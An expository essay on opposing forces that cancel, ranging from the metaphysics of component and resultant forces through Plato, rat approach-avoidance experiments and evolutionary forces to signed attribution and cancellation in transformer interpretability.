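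Now suppose that Tybalt and Juliet are alone again and each exerts 20 N, so Romeo stays where he is. Neither force contributes to an acceleration, because there is none, and we can't calculate shares without dividing by a resultant of zero. But each force makes a difference. Without Juliet, Romeo would accelerate towards the cliff at 0.4 metres per second squared, and without Tybalt he would accelerate away from it at the same rate. If neither were touching him, removing either one would change nothing.

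Someone who accepts only the resultant force can agree with all of these claims about what would happen. Residualism adds that they are true because each force is preventing the other from moving Romeo.

### Is a zero resultant a force?

Physicists say interchangeably that the photon has zero mass and that it is massless. Balashov (1999), in *Zero-value physical quantities*, argues that these are really different, because having zero mass is having a property, while being massless is having no mass. Wilson relies on the same distinction when she says that a force of zero acts on a body at rest.

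One of Balashov's arguments is that if several things each have a certain kind of quantity, they can't combine into something that lacks that kind of quantity altogether. Applied to forces, this means that two forces of 50 N in opposite directions must combine into a force of some size, even if that size is zero.

Massin replies that a result need not contain the things that went into it. A person's wealth is what remains of their assets after we subtract their debts, and the debts are not part of it. If someone has £1,000 and owes £1,000, nothing remains, "not even a null something". Balashov's argument assumes that forces don't combine by subtraction, but residualism holds that they do. The analogy blocks the argument, but it doesn't show that null forces don't exist, because we can equally well describe the person as having a net worth of zero.

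Massin argues that a null force can't be a force because it would have no direction. We specify a force's direction by the angle it makes with some fixed line, and there is no reason to give a null force one angle rather than another. Even an angle of zero would give it a direction, that of the line itself. The objection doesn't apply to Wilson's example of temperature, which has a size but no direction.

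The argument depends on the premise that every force must have a direction. Mathematicians count the zero vector as a vector even though it has no particular direction, since otherwise the sum of two vectors would not always be a vector. Wilson could likewise count a zero force as a force. She would have to allow a force without a direction, but perhaps only in this one case.

Who is right matters little to how balanced forces differ from no force. Wilson could say that a null force exists only where influences balance, which would distinguish the crate with ropes from the crate without them, but the null force would still be the same however hard the ropes pulled. As Massin notes, a component realist can attribute the difference to the component forces, whatever the resultant is.

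### Other ways to keep both kinds of force

Like residualism, primitivism treats both components and resultants as real. On this view, which Massin credits to Alastair Wilson, vector addition is a basic way of making one thing out of others, just as putting parts together makes a whole. A resultant is nothing over and above its components, so it doesn't compete with them as a cause and isn't an extra force to add to them. Primitivism also allows a literal reading of the parallelogram of forces, without dividing forces into parts that the diagram doesn't show.

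Massin raises two objections to primitivism. First, it can't assign responsibility for Romeo's fall, because all we can say on that view is that Tybalt's and Juliet's forces combined to cause it. Second, it requires null forces, because a resultant made out of two real forces must be real too, even when its size is zero. Both objections are weaker than they look if signed contributions are acceptable and a null force can lack a direction.

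Moore proposed a related model in 2012, in which the resultant is a mixture of the component forces. When the components overlap in space and time, they form something that is not identical to them taken separately, but they continue to exist within it. Both pulls on the crate would therefore still exist when they balance. Massin doubts that this explains much. Hermann Grassmann used the addition of forces to explain colour mixing in 1854, and it isn't obvious that mixture is better understood than the addition of forces.

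We could also return to the idea that each force causes its own acceleration. With 20 N on each side, Romeo would have an acceleration of 0.4 towards the cliff and another of 0.4 away from it. Massin objects that these accelerations are merely potential and that no instrument could measure them. The overcounting problem would also return, since the total acceleration might be one more to add. Dethier replies that the demand for observability would also rule out the "real" total acceleration that Massin wants to keep, because people only observe how a body accelerates relative to themselves.

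### The costs of residualism

Massin admits that residualism has its own drawbacks. It treats some ways of dividing a force as more natural than others, although there are infinitely many. He defends his choice by pointing out that equal and opposite forces are physically special, because they put a body under tension or compression. In his early draft, he also raises the worry that an apple's weight would divide at a different point in air, in water and in every other fluid, which suggests that a force has infinitely many parts.

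Residualism also risks circularity, because dividing a force into two parts at right angles already treats it as a vector sum, and residualism is supposed to explain vector sums. Massin could accept primitive composition for this step alone. Alternatively, he suggests that forces break when they meet, and that each is replaced by two new ones. If this happens instantly, the original forces never act on the body together. If it takes time, they both act on it for a while without combining. Massin concedes that the first version is revisionist and the second speculative.

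The problem is worse for some bodies at rest. Suppose three ropes pull on a ring with 10 N each, at angles of 120 degrees to one another. The resultant is zero, but no two of the pulls are directly opposed, so we have to divide them into components to find forces that counter each other. Massin's rule is to divide forces along and across the resultant, but a zero resultant has no direction, so any line through the ring would serve equally well. The components cancel whichever line we choose, but the choice determines which forces oppose which, and Massin wanted that to be a fact about nature rather than about our method of adding.

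The other main disadvantage of residualism is that it gives forces the power to prevent other forces from accelerating things, whereas most theories give them only the power to accelerate things. Massin considers this addition acceptable because we know exactly when a force exercises each power, and because we can feel and measure the stress that results when two forces counter each other.

These problems all come from trying to keep both the resultant and the components. Dethier avoids them by treating only the forces that belong to particular interactions as causes, and the total as encoding their joint effect. On his view, two horizontal forces act on the crate with ropes and none on the crate without them, and he needs neither privileged divisions nor a second power. He can't say that Tybalt alone moved Romeo, but he can say that Tybalt's force contributed 20 N and Juliet's −10 N.

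## Does the reasoning about forces apply to drives?

We can show that two ropes are pulling on a motionless crate by cutting one of them. People have long reasoned about desires in a similar way. Massin lists Wilhelm Wundt and Henry Sidgwick among the writers who used the composition of forces as a model for how motives combine. One ancient version of the idea concerns a null case, in which a thirsty man doesn't drink.

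### Plato's thirsty man

In Book IV of the *Republic*, Plato asks whether we learn, get angry and want food with different parts of the soul or with the whole soul each time. His character Socrates relies on what scholars call the principle of opposites, that one thing cannot do or undergo opposites at the same time, in the same respect and in relation to the same thing. A man who stands still while moving his hands is consistent with this principle, because one part of him is at rest and another part is moving. A top spinning on the spot is also consistent with it, because the top is at rest with respect to its axis and in motion with respect to its circumference.

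Socrates then argues as follows:

1. Wanting something and rejecting it are opposites, like pulling it closer and pushing it away.
2. Some people are thirsty and yet refuse to drink.
3. By the principle of opposites, whatever urges them to drink must be different from whatever holds them back.

Socrates calls the first appetite and the second reason. He adds a third part, spirit, because of a story about a man named Leontius, who noticed some corpses at the place of execution. Leontius wanted to look and was disgusted with himself. He covered his face at first, but then ran up to the bodies and told his eyes to take their fill. Socrates concludes that anger can fight desire, and that it must also differ from reason, since children are full of anger long before they can reason.

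Socrates admits that the principle is a hypothesis, and that everything he concludes from it fails if it is false. But the first step of the argument is weaker than the principle. Ropes can pull a crate left and right at once, even though it can't move both ways. If wanting and rejecting are more like pulls than like movements, an undivided soul could be subject to both. Socrates himself says that one of an archer's hands pushes the bow away while the other draws it in, so two sources of force act on one bow.

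The condition "in the same respect" is harder to satisfy. Perhaps the man wants the drink because it is wet and rejects it because it would make him ill. Socrates insists that thirst is a desire for drink as such, not for good drink, so that nobody can explain the refusal as part of the thirst. But if the thirst is for drink as such and the refusal is of unhealthy drink, they may not be opposites in relation to the same thing.

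The argument may also prove too much. Someone who is thirsty but too tired to get up has two conflicting appetites, so by the same reasoning appetite itself should have parts. Paul Shorey explains in the notes to his translation that Descartes rejected the division altogether, holding that the soul was a unit and its supposed lower part was really the body.

Plato's argument supports only the modest claim that the urge and the refusal have different sources. Even this assumes that the man is thirsty, which we can't tell just from seeing that he doesn't drink. His urge and his refusal also aren't evenly matched, because Plato says that whatever forbids him to drink "masters" whatever urges him to. To find out whether motives ever balance, psychologists needed a way to measure them.

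### From conflict to measurement

The psychologist Kurt Lewin described behaviour in terms of forces. According to Brown's *The Motivation of Behavior* (1961), Lewin held that opposed forces raise a person's total tension, especially if a barrier prevents the person from leaving, and that this tension leads to restlessness or fits of anger. If so, we could tell a conflicted person from an indifferent one even when neither acts.

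Agitated behaviour is ambiguous evidence of tension. Brown discusses chimpanzees that were used to getting water by pressing a plunger. When the experimenter turned the water off, they pressed harder. Frustration may have increased their motivation, but they may also have learned that a hard push sometimes works when a gentle one fails.

Brown's own test for a blocked tendency is more useful. Suppose we train a cat to approach a white square at the end of an alley and, in a different place, to avoid a black circle. If we then put the circle beside the square, the cat may stay away. If it approaches again once we remove the circle, the tendency to approach was probably still there while the circle was present. If it doesn't, a tendency may still have been blocked, because a weak one could have died out in the meantime.

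Neal Miller turned this kind of conflict into a quantitative model, which he summarised in a chapter of Krech and Klein's *Theoretical Models and Personality Theory* (1952). It has five assumptions:

1. The tendency to approach a goal is stronger the nearer the animal is to it.
2. The tendency to avoid something it fears is also stronger the nearer the animal is to it.
3. Avoidance increases more steeply with nearness than approach does.
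4. A stronger drive, such as greater hunger or fear, raises the whole of the corresponding curve.
5. When two incompatible responses conflict, the stronger one occurs.

In 1948 Judson Brown tested the first four. He trained one group of hungry rats to run down a short alley for food, and another group to avoid the place in it where they had received an electric shock. Each rat wore a harness attached to a recording device. When Brown stopped the rat at a chosen point, the device measured in grams how hard the rat pulled. Rats in both groups pulled harder when nearer the place where they had received the food or the shock, but the pull of the frightened rats fell off faster with distance. A stronger shock during training increased the pull away from the shock at both near and far points, and more hours without food increased the pull towards the food.

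In this experiment, Brown measured each tendency in rats that had been given no reason to have the other, so no rat was in conflict. The measurements could therefore be used to predict what would happen when a rat had both tendencies.

### Where the curves cross

Some made-up numbers show how the prediction works. Suppose a rat has been both fed and shocked at one end of an alley. At d centimetres from that end, it pulls towards the food with 60 − 0.2d grams and away from it with 120 − 0.8d grams. At 140 cm the pulls are 32 and 8 grams, so the rat advances. At 50 cm they are 50 and 80 grams, so it retreats. At 100 cm both are 40 grams, so the rat should stop there.

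The rat stops only because the avoidance curve is steeper than the approach curve. If approach were steeper, a rat that started farther from the food than the crossing point would back away, and one that started closer would run all the way to the food. The two drives would still be equal at the crossing point, but the slightest disturbance would send the rat away from it.

Experiments confirmed that rats in such a conflict go part of the way and stop, and that they get closer if they are hungrier or less afraid. In the model, if the rat becomes hungrier, so that it pulls towards the food with 72 − 0.2d grams, it stops at 80 cm, where both pulls are 56 grams. If instead its fear weakens to 108 − 0.8d grams, it also stops at 80 cm, but both pulls are 44 grams. In both cases the rat ends up more afraid than it was at 100 cm, even though in the second case we made the place less frightening.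 Miller used this to explain why patients in psychotherapy sometimes become more anxious after a therapist has reduced their fear.

None of this depends on the curves being straight, and Miller said any curves with the right slopes would work. *Approach-Avoidance Conflict* (1970) later measured the running speeds of 16 rats in a 20-foot runway and found that the approach curve had a bend.

Miller's fifth assumption is that the stronger response wins, rather than that opposing pulls add. Both rules predict that the rat will stop where the two pulls are equal. But at 140 cm, addition predicts that the rat will pull towards the food with 32 − 8 = 24 grams, while on the simplest reading of Miller's rule it will pull with the full 32. So we can't tell from where a rat stops whether its drives add as forces do. To find out, an experimenter would have to measure how hard a rat pulls while it is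 in conflict.

### Does one drive change the other?

The prediction also assumes that hunger is as strong in a frightened rat as in a calm one. John Conger's experiments with alcohol come closest to removing one of the two opposing drives. He found that alcohol reduced the pull of frightened rats much more than the pull of hungry ones. He then trained hungry rats to approach food and gave them shocks when they reached it. As the model predicts, they were more likely to return to the food after an injection of alcohol than after one of salt water.

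This result fits cancellation, but a rat would also return to the food if fear had been suppressing its hunger and alcohol lifted the suppression. Pure gating, in which fear only switches hunger off, is unlikely, because Brown's frightened rats pulled away from the shock even when there was no food. But fear could both suppress hunger and push the rat away.

There is some evidence that pain, at least, weakens hunger. *A distinct parabrachial–to–lateral hypothalamus circuit for motivational suppression of feeding by nociception* (2021) describes a test in which mice that had fasted overnight could reach liquid food only by standing on an electrified grid. A current of 0.12 milliamps kept them from eating much. The researchers proposed that pain signals reach a brain region involved in feeding and reduce the motivation to eat. If they are right, measuring hunger in the absence of pain overstates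 how strongly hunger opposes pain when both are present.

In the same experiment, a current of 0.7 milliamps reduced eating by about as much as the weaker one, but the mice moved around the chamber very differently. Measuring only how much they ate would have missed this difference.

*Estimating foraging behavior in rodents using a modified paradigm measuring threat imminence* (2023) argues that experiments often measure approach and avoidance separately and so miss the conflict between them. Measuring only the conflict would be no better, because we would have nothing to compare it with. *Parallel ventral hippocampus-lateral septum pathways differentially regulate approach-avoidance conflict* (2022) tested the same animals with a reward cue alone, a shock cue alone, and both cues together in one arm of a maze. We can therefore check whether the responses to each cue alone predict the response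 to both.

Even then, a rule that works on average might not hold for every animal. *Characterizing Different Strategies for Resolving Approach-Avoidance Conflict* (2021) describes 69 rats that received the same training, first to avoid shocks, then to press a lever for sugar, and finally to deal with the signals for both together. The rats resolved the conflict in different ways.

### Evolutionary forces

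Philosophers of biology have argued in more detail about what the comparison with forces requires. In *The Nature of Selection*, Elliott Sober treats evolutionary theory as a theory of forces. Natural selection, mutation, migration and drift (random changes because populations are finite) all affect how common a gene variant is. The Hardy–Weinberg law says that gene frequencies stay the same without any of them, so it corresponds to Newton's first law.

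*The fate of the received view of natural selection*, a forum post by an evolutionary geneticist who doubts the force view, describes its advocates' favourite example, in which mutation keeps producing a harmful variant while selection removes it. In a simple model of organisms with one copy of each gene, let q be the variant's frequency, u the mutation rate and s the disadvantage of carrying it. Each generation, mutation raises q by about u(1 − q) and selection lowers it by about sq(1 − q). The two changes cancel when q = u/s. If u is 1 in 100,000 and s is 1%, the frequency settles at 1 in 1,000.

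A neutral variant could also stay at 1 in 1,000 in a very large population, with nothing pushing it either way. But if mutation stopped, only the harmful variant would become rarer.

Critics who defend a statistical interpretation, such as Denis Walsh, deny that selection and drift are causes. On their view, only individual births, deaths and acts of reproduction cause anything, and "selection" and "drift" summarise the results. This goes further than the resultant-only view of forces, which treats the total force as a real cause.

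In *Evolutionary and Newtonian Forces*, Velasco and Hitchcock (2014) identify four alleged differences behind such criticism. Newtonian forces, unlike evolutionary ones, supposedly can be considered in isolation, have laws that specify their sources, combine in a straightforward way, and are intermediate steps in chains of causes. They reply that each objection rests on a misunderstanding of Newtonian forces. Critics tend to have gravity in mind, they argue, but selection is more like friction or the force of a spring. In the mutation example, the push from selection depends on how common the variant already is, just as the force of a spring depends on how far it is stretched.

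Drift is the hardest case. In *Is Genetic Drift a Force?*, Pence (2016) argues that two common objections don't rule out calling it a force. The objections are that drift has no predictable direction, and that it is part of being an evolving population rather than something that acts on one. Even if drift is a force, it can't hold selection in balance, because it might offset selection by chance in one generation but is as likely to reinforce it in the next.

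Researchers also disagree about what happens when no forces act. Daniel McShea and Robert Brandon argue that the natural state of an evolving system is change, not constancy. Gouvêa (2015), in *Explanation and the Evolutionary First Law(s)*, responds that the Hardy–Weinberg law is still a legitimate choice of zero-force law, because the answer depends on which processes we decide to treat as background. If a population's variants stay equally common, it is therefore in its zero state under the Hardy–Weinberg law, whereas McShea and Brandon's account implies that something must be holding it there.

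### Three conditions

These disputes suggest that we can treat drives as component forces if three conditions hold:

- **Independent sources.** Each drive has a source that fixes its strength, whatever the other drive is doing.
- **A rule of combination.** We know how the strengths of the drives determine the outcome.
- **A zero state.** We know what would happen if none of the drives were active.

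Brown's experiment meets these conditions only in part. Hunger and fear have separate sources, time without food and past shocks, but the experiment could not show that the two drives stay independent when both are present. Miller's rule for combining them is one of at least two that fit where the rats stopped. The zero state is clear for pull on a harness but less clear for behaviour in general, since a rat that is neither hungry nor afraid may wander about rather than stand still.

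A transformer adds its components' contributions together, at least until the final normalisation, but experiments are needed to determine whether one component's contribution is independent of another's.

A null result can mean different things under different rules for combining drives. Suppose hunger alone moves an animal 5 units towards food, and fear has a strength of 3 units in the other direction. With a threshold, the animal moves only if the total is more than 4 units either way, so it stays still because the total is 2. With an interaction, fear also cuts the strength of hunger by two fifths, from 5 to 3, so the animal stays still because the two drives cancel.

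| Rule | Hunger alone | Fear alone | Both together | Prediction from adding the separate results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | +5 | −3 | +2 | +2 |
| Threshold | +5 | 0 | 0 | +5 |
| Interaction | +5 | −3 | 0 | +2 |

The animal stays still in two of these cases. In the threshold case, hunger exceeds fear by 2 units, which isn't enough to move the animal. In the interaction case, the drives balance only after fear has weakened hunger, so someone who measured them separately would expect the animal to advance.

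### When only some of the conditions hold

If we know the sources of two drives but not how they combine, we can still say that the animal has both dispositions. The cat approaches the square when only the square is present and avoids the circle when only the circle is present, which is good evidence of two tendencies. But we can't infer from the cat's standing still that the tendencies are equally strong, or say how much each contributes.

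If we know the rule but the strengths aren't independent, the components may still be real. Suppose you push a book sideways with 3 N and it doesn't move, because friction from the table pushes back with 3 N. Both forces are real, and they add up to zero. If you stop pushing, the friction disappears too, and the book stays where it is. If you could remove the friction instead, the book would start to move. Gating produced the same pattern in the toy example, so the test that distinguished gating from cancellation works only if removing one component leaves the other unchanged. Otherwise, we need other evidence of what each component was doing before we intervened, such as the stress in the book.

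Without an agreed zero state, we can compare components but can't say whether they oppose each other. Contributions of +2 and −2 cancel. If we measure each from a baseline 3 units lower, they become +5 and +1, which point the same way and add up to 6. The difference between them is still 4, so any prediction that depends only on that difference stays the same. Whether the components are "opposing" and their total is "null" depends on the baseline, so anyone who uses those words has to justify the baseline they chose.

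## How can a network's output be divided into opposing contributions?

A transformer adds its components' outputs by design, so we know how they combine, whereas Miller had to guess how hunger and fear combine in a rat. This lets us calculate a signed score for each component from a single run, without removing anything.

### The sum behind an answer

A language model predicts the next token from the final vector at the last position in the text. Let e be the vector for the token at that position before any layer has changed it, aᵢ the vector that attention head i adds there, and mₗ the vector that MLP layer l adds. The final vector is

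x = e + Σ aᵢ + Σ mₗ.

In practice, programs join the results of all the heads in a layer into one long vector and multiply it by a single matrix. Elhage and colleagues show that we get exactly the same answer if we cut this matrix into one block per head, multiply each head's result by its own block, and add the products.

Some recent models no longer use a plain sum of layer outputs. *Depth Memory* (2026) describes Attention Residuals, a design in which each layer's input is a weighted average of earlier outputs, with weights that depend on those outputs. The large language model in *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) uses a version with plain sums within blocks of layers and weighted averages between blocks. The weights are always positive, so they can shrink a contribution but not reverse its sign. However, changing one layer's output also changes the weights on the others. Another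 design has several residual streams that mix from layer to layer. Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *Ablate and Rescue*, point out that most methods for interpreting transformers assume a single stream and don't apply directly to this design.

### Direct logit attribution

For each token in its vocabulary, a model has a fixed vector, the token's output direction. To calculate the token's logit, the model divides x by its typical size ρ (the root mean square of its entries) and takes the dot product with the output direction, which means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. If u is the output direction of answer A minus that of answer B, the readout is

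R = u·x / ρ.

Since x is a sum, we can expand this to

R = (u·e + Σ u·aᵢ + Σ u·mₗ) / ρ.

Each term is the score that direct logit attribution gives to one component. A positive score favours A, a negative score favours B, and the scores add up to the readout.

*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) applies this formula to Qwen3-4B, an open language model. Each prompt contains twelve sentences, each followed by one of two arbitrary labels such as "foo" or "bar", and then a new sentence for the model to label. On average, the model favoured the correct label by 0.68 nats. The attention heads in the last six layers contributed +0.66, the heads in the nine layers before those contributed +0.14, and the late MLP layers contributed −0.11. The sum of all the scores on each prompt differed from the model's own readout by only 0.045 nats on average.

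A small example shows how the scores can cancel. Suppose the final vector has two entries, u = (1, −1), and only three components write anything:

| Component | Vector it writes | Dot product with u | Score (divided by ρ = 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head 1 | (3, 1) | +2 | +0.4 |
| Head 2 | (1, 4) | −3 | −0.6 |
| MLP layer | (1, 0) | +1 | +0.2 |
| Total | (5, 5) | 0 | 0 |

Head 1 and the MLP layer favour A, but head 2 offsets their combined contribution, so the model favours neither answer.

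### The normalisation step

The scores add up to the readout exactly, but they only approximate the effect of removing a component. The divisor ρ depends on the whole final vector, so removing head 2 also changes ρ. The remaining vector is (4, 1), whose typical size is about 2.9 instead of 5. The readout becomes 3/2.9, or about +1.03, rather than the +0.6 we would expect from head 2's score of −0.6.

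In general, if c is the vector we remove and ρ′ is the new divisor, the readout falls by

u·c/ρ′ + R(1 − ρ/ρ′).

Direct logit attribution uses ρ in place of ρ′. The first term then becomes the component's score, and the second disappears.

Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, measured this error for the attention heads of GPT-2 Small on 1,000 passages of text. They compared each head's score with its true direct effect, which they found by subtracting the head's vector from the final vector and recalculating the logit. The average error was 49% of the average effect. They then trained a version of the model with a fixed scaling in place of normalisation, and the error fell to zero.

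The 49% figure is for the logit of a single token, which need not be close to zero. The error is less serious for a null readout. If R = 0, the second term in the formula vanishes, and the first has the same sign as the score because ρ′ is positive. Normalisation can then change the apparent size of an opposing contribution, but it can't make it look like a supporting one.

In *READ*, Trędowicz, Kubaty and colleagues (2026) discuss a related problem in networks that classify videos. A vector that points the same way as the final vector still gets a score, even though it only makes the final vector longer and normalisation undoes the lengthening. If the readout is zero, such a vector scores zero anyway. They solve the problem by adding each layer's vector gradually and averaging the output's sensitivity along the way.

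### What a direct score leaves out

Direct logit attribution also ignores any effect that a component has through later layers. Gao and Gao's experiments show how much this can matter. They identify heads, which they call readers, that attend to the examples most like the new sentence and copy their labels. To measure the effect of twenty readers, they ran the model on a second set of prompts, with one example sentence swapped for one of the opposite kind. With one type of label, the swap lowered the readout by 1.80 nats. Patching in only the twenty readers' outputs from the second set lowered it by 1.08 nats.

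Most of this effect was indirect. When Gao and Gao also held the inputs to the heads and MLPs in the last six layers at their original values, the drop shrank to 0.39 nats. The other 0.69 nats therefore passed through those later components, and direct logit attribution would have attributed it to them instead of the readers.

*Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) warns that if a component affects the output mainly through later components, its direct score describes only a side effect. For example, a head may affect the answer by changing which tokens a later head attends to. Direct scores can also mislead when later heads erase what an earlier head wrote, as Janiak, Rager and colleagues found in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (2023).

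### From components to paths

We can include indirect effects by scoring paths, which are routes from an input to the output through the network's units. In a transformer with one layer of attention, no MLPs and no normalisation, Elhage and colleagues get the paths by multiplying out the layers. If we hold the attention weights fixed, the output is the sum of a direct term for the current token and one term for each head. Most networks also have steps that we can't multiply out this way, so we need calculus to divide their outputs among paths.

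The method of Liu and colleagues, Complete Path Contribution, starts from a baseline input, such as a black image, and moves in a straight line to the actual input. Let α be the fraction of the distance covered. For a path from input x₁ through units h₁ and h₂ to the output y, the contribution is

C = ∫₀¹ (∂y/∂h₂) (∂h₂/∂h₁) (∂h₁/∂x₁) (dx₁/dα) dα.

Each factor in brackets except the last is a gradient, which measures how quickly one unit changes with the unit before it. Multiplying these gradients together and by dx₁/dα gives the rate at which this path changes the output at a given point on the line. The integral adds up these changes from the baseline to the input.

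By the chain rule of calculus, the rates for all the paths add up to the total rate at which the output changes. The paths' contributions therefore add up to the difference between the output on the actual input and the output on the baseline. The contributions of all the paths through a unit add up to that unit's contribution, which *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) uses to study units. If every path passes through exactly one unit in a set, the contributions of the units in that set add up to the same output difference. Liu and colleagues call this property hierarchical completeness. The formula for a single path is equivalent to a measure that Kaiji Lu and colleagues introduced in 2020, but they did not use it to compare cancellation at different levels.

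### A worked example

Liu and colleagues' small network computes d = a + b − ab. The inputs a and b each affect the output d directly and through a middle unit c = ab, which has a weight of −1 in d. If the input is a = −1 and b = 2, and the baseline is zero for both, the points on the line from the baseline to the input are a = −α and b = 2α, with α going from 0 to 1.

Consider the path from a through c to d. The output falls by 1 for each unit increase in c, so the first gradient is −1. The second is the rate at which c changes with a, which is b, or 2α. Finally, a changes at a rate of −1 as α increases. The product is (−1)(2α)(−1) = 2α, and its integral from 0 to 1 is 1. The same method gives the other contributions:

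| Path | Rate of change at α | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| a → d | (1)(−1) = −1 | −1 |
| a → c → d | (−1)(2α)(−1) = 2α | +1 |
| b → d | (1)(2) = 2 | +2 |
| b → c → d | (−1)(−α)(2) = 2α | +1 |

The total is 3, which matches the output, since −1 + 2 − (−1)(2) = 3. The paths from b contribute 3 between them, and the paths from a contribute −1 and +1, which cancel. If we had calculated one score per input, a would have scored zero, just like an input with no connection to the output.

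But a still affects the output, even though its total is zero. If we set a to zero and leave b at 2, the output falls from 3 to 2. The total differs from this effect because c is a product. It adds 2 to the output only if both a and b are active, and the method divides this 2 equally between them. Removing just the path from a through c lowers the output by 2 if the path from b through c is intact, and by nothing if that path has already been removed. The contribution of 1 is the average of these two effects.

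In this network, each path's contribution equals its Shapley value, which is the average effect of removing that path across all combinations of the other paths being present or absent. Liu and colleagues note that the two need not be equal in general.

### Gross and net contribution

Let E be the sum of a unit's positive contributions and I the sum of its negative ones. Liu and colleagues define

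net = E + I, gross = E − I, cancellation = gross / |net|.

The cancellation ratio is 1 if all the contributions have the same sign, and it grows as opposing contributions come closer to balancing. In the worked example, the four paths have a gross contribution of 5 and a net contribution of 3, so the ratio is about 1.7. If we divide the output between the two inputs instead, the contributions are 0 and 3, and the ratio is 1.

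The ratio therefore depends on how finely we divide the output. Splitting a part never changes the net contribution, but it raises the gross if the new parts have opposite signs and otherwise leaves it the same. We can make the ratio as large as we like with such splits, for example by rewriting a head's contribution of +1 as +1,001 and −1,000. Massin faced the same difficulty with forces, which we can divide in infinitely many ways.

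In a network, we have a better reason to prefer some divisions over others. Each head computes its vector separately, with its own weights, whereas nothing in the network computes the +1,001 or the −1,000. A finer division can still be meaningful if it follows a real step in the computation. For example, Wang splits a head's score among the tokens the head attended to, since the head's output is a sum with one term for each token.

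There is also evidence that the positive and negative totals predict experimental results. In a small network that recognises handwritten digits, Liu and colleagues replaced the signals on all of one neuron's positive paths with their baseline values, then did the same for its negative paths. Across 100 combinations of input digit and output, the resulting changes were close to E and I. They also found that cancellation was common in the image networks they trained.

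When the net contribution is exactly zero, the ratio gross / |net| is undefined. Trędowicz and colleagues use the inverse, |net| / gross, which is 0 under complete cancellation and 1 when all the contributions agree. A patch of video can have a low total score because no layer found evidence there or because evidence from different layers cancelled, and they want to know which. If nothing contributes at all, the inverse is also undefined.

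For a null readout, reporting the gross contribution alone is simpler. In the earlier toy example with two heads, direct logit attribution gives a gross contribution of 4 nats in model 1, where the heads cancel, and zero in the other three models. A large gross contribution is thus a sign of cancellation, but a gross contribution of zero could mean that nothing relevant is present, that one head is gating the other, or that the measure is too coarse.

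### Finding the strongest paths

The number of paths multiplies with every layer. A network with 784 inputs and twelve layers of 128 units has about 10²⁸ of them, far too many to list. Liu and colleagues' program finds the strongest without examining the rest:

1. It groups paths by how they begin, and calculates an upper limit on the strength of any path with that beginning.
2. It takes the beginning with the highest limit and extends it by one unit in every possible way, with a new limit for each extension.
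3. When a complete path has an exact strength at least as great as every remaining limit, no unexamined path can beat it, so the program outputs it and continues to the next.

Strength here means the size of a path's contribution, regardless of its sign. The search can therefore find two strong paths that cancel, even if the unit they share has a net contribution of zero. It is less suited to finding opposition spread over many weak paths.

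On the twelve-layer network, the program found the 100,000 strongest paths in 11 minutes on a laptop, using up to 80 GB of memory. It is not guaranteed to stay this fast on much larger networks, and a single table of the gradients between units would take 2.5 terabytes of memory for GPT-2 Small, which is tiny by current standards. Liu and colleagues tested their method on digit classifiers, a model of the mouse retina and an image transformer, but not on a language model. In the image transformer, they grouped paths by the attention heads the paths passed through in two chosen layers, and did not follow individual neurons.

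### Where zero is

Any path contribution is relative to a baseline. If we start the worked example from a = 0 and b = 2 instead of from zero for both, only a changes along the line, and its two paths contribute −1 and +2. Their total of +1 equals the amount by which the output fell when we set a to zero. So the two paths cancel when we measure how a and b together produce the output from a baseline of zero, but not when we measure what a adds with b already present.

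Liu and colleagues tested how much the choice of baseline matters for one neuron in a digit classifier, using black, grey and white images and the average of many digits as baselines. In general, more than 80% of the strongest paths under the black baseline were also among the strongest under each of the others, and most paths kept their sign. On a few images, however, nearly every path changed sign between two baselines. The neuron's activity on these images was higher than on one baseline and lower than on the other, so one calculation traced an increase and the other a decrease.

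Direct logit attribution has a baseline too, because a head's score compares the vector it wrote with a vector of zeros. A head that writes the same thing on every prompt can therefore get a high score without responding to the prompt. When Wang screened heads for sensitivity to the examples in a prompt, he subtracted each head's average score on prompts with shuffled labels. A head that scores +0.3 on the real prompt and averages +0.5 on the shuffled ones favours the correct answer relative to the zero baseline, but opposes it relative to the shuffled baseline, with an adjusted score of −0.2.

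## Why do common search methods miss components that cancel?

Direct logit attribution gives every component a signed score, but measures only the component's direct effect on the output. To include effects through later layers, researchers intervene on components, one at a time or in groups, or use gradients to estimate what an intervention would do. Any of these methods can find nothing even when strong opposing contributions are active.

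### Removing both sides at once

In the toy example where heads A and B contribute +2 and −2, we can detect the cancellation only by removing each head separately and then both together. In a real model, this requires knowing which heads belong to which side, which nobody knows at the start of a search.

Testing every component individually can take too much computation. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) count 2.7 billion neuron activations in a 70-billion-parameter model on one 1,024-token prompt. One shortcut they test is to patch large blocks of components together and look first inside the blocks with the largest effects. A block containing components that cancel each other has a small total effect, so this search reaches it late, if at all.

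Another of their shortcuts avoids this problem by intervening on random subsets. A component's score is the average effect of the subsets that include it, minus the average effect of those that don't. Suppose we remove each head in the toy example with probability one-half. Removing A alone moves the readout by −2, removing B alone moves it by +2, and removing both or neither leaves it unchanged. Subsets with A have an average effect of −1 and subsets without A have an average effect of +1, so A scores −2, the same as the effect of removing it alone. B is removed equally often in both groups, so its effect drops out of the difference.

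This works only if the effects are additive. If B gates A, removing B alone moves the readout by +2, while removing A alone or both together has no effect. The same calculation then gives −1 for A and +1 for B, which looks like weaker cancellation. Kramár and colleagues show that, under a simple model of interactions, this bias is proportional to the chance of including each component in the removed set. With a chance of 1 in 100, A would score only −0.02.

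### Keeping only the parts that help

Researchers usually search for a circuit, a small set of components responsible for a behaviour. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) describe the two usual tests of a circuit. Removing it should make performance worse, and it should reproduce the behaviour on its own. Including a head that pushes against the correct answer makes a circuit do worse on the first test, because removing that head improves performance.

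Such heads can matter a great deal. In *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026) asked models to infer an arithmetic operation from examples, one of which followed a different rule. When the conflicting example made Qwen3-4B change a correct answer to a wrong one, the new answer followed that example's rule 81% of the time. They looked for late heads whose support for the correct operation fell most when the conflicting example was present, and for earlier heads that were especially sensitive to its position. Masking a few of these heads, which a search that kept only helpful heads would have discarded, improved performance by over 10%.

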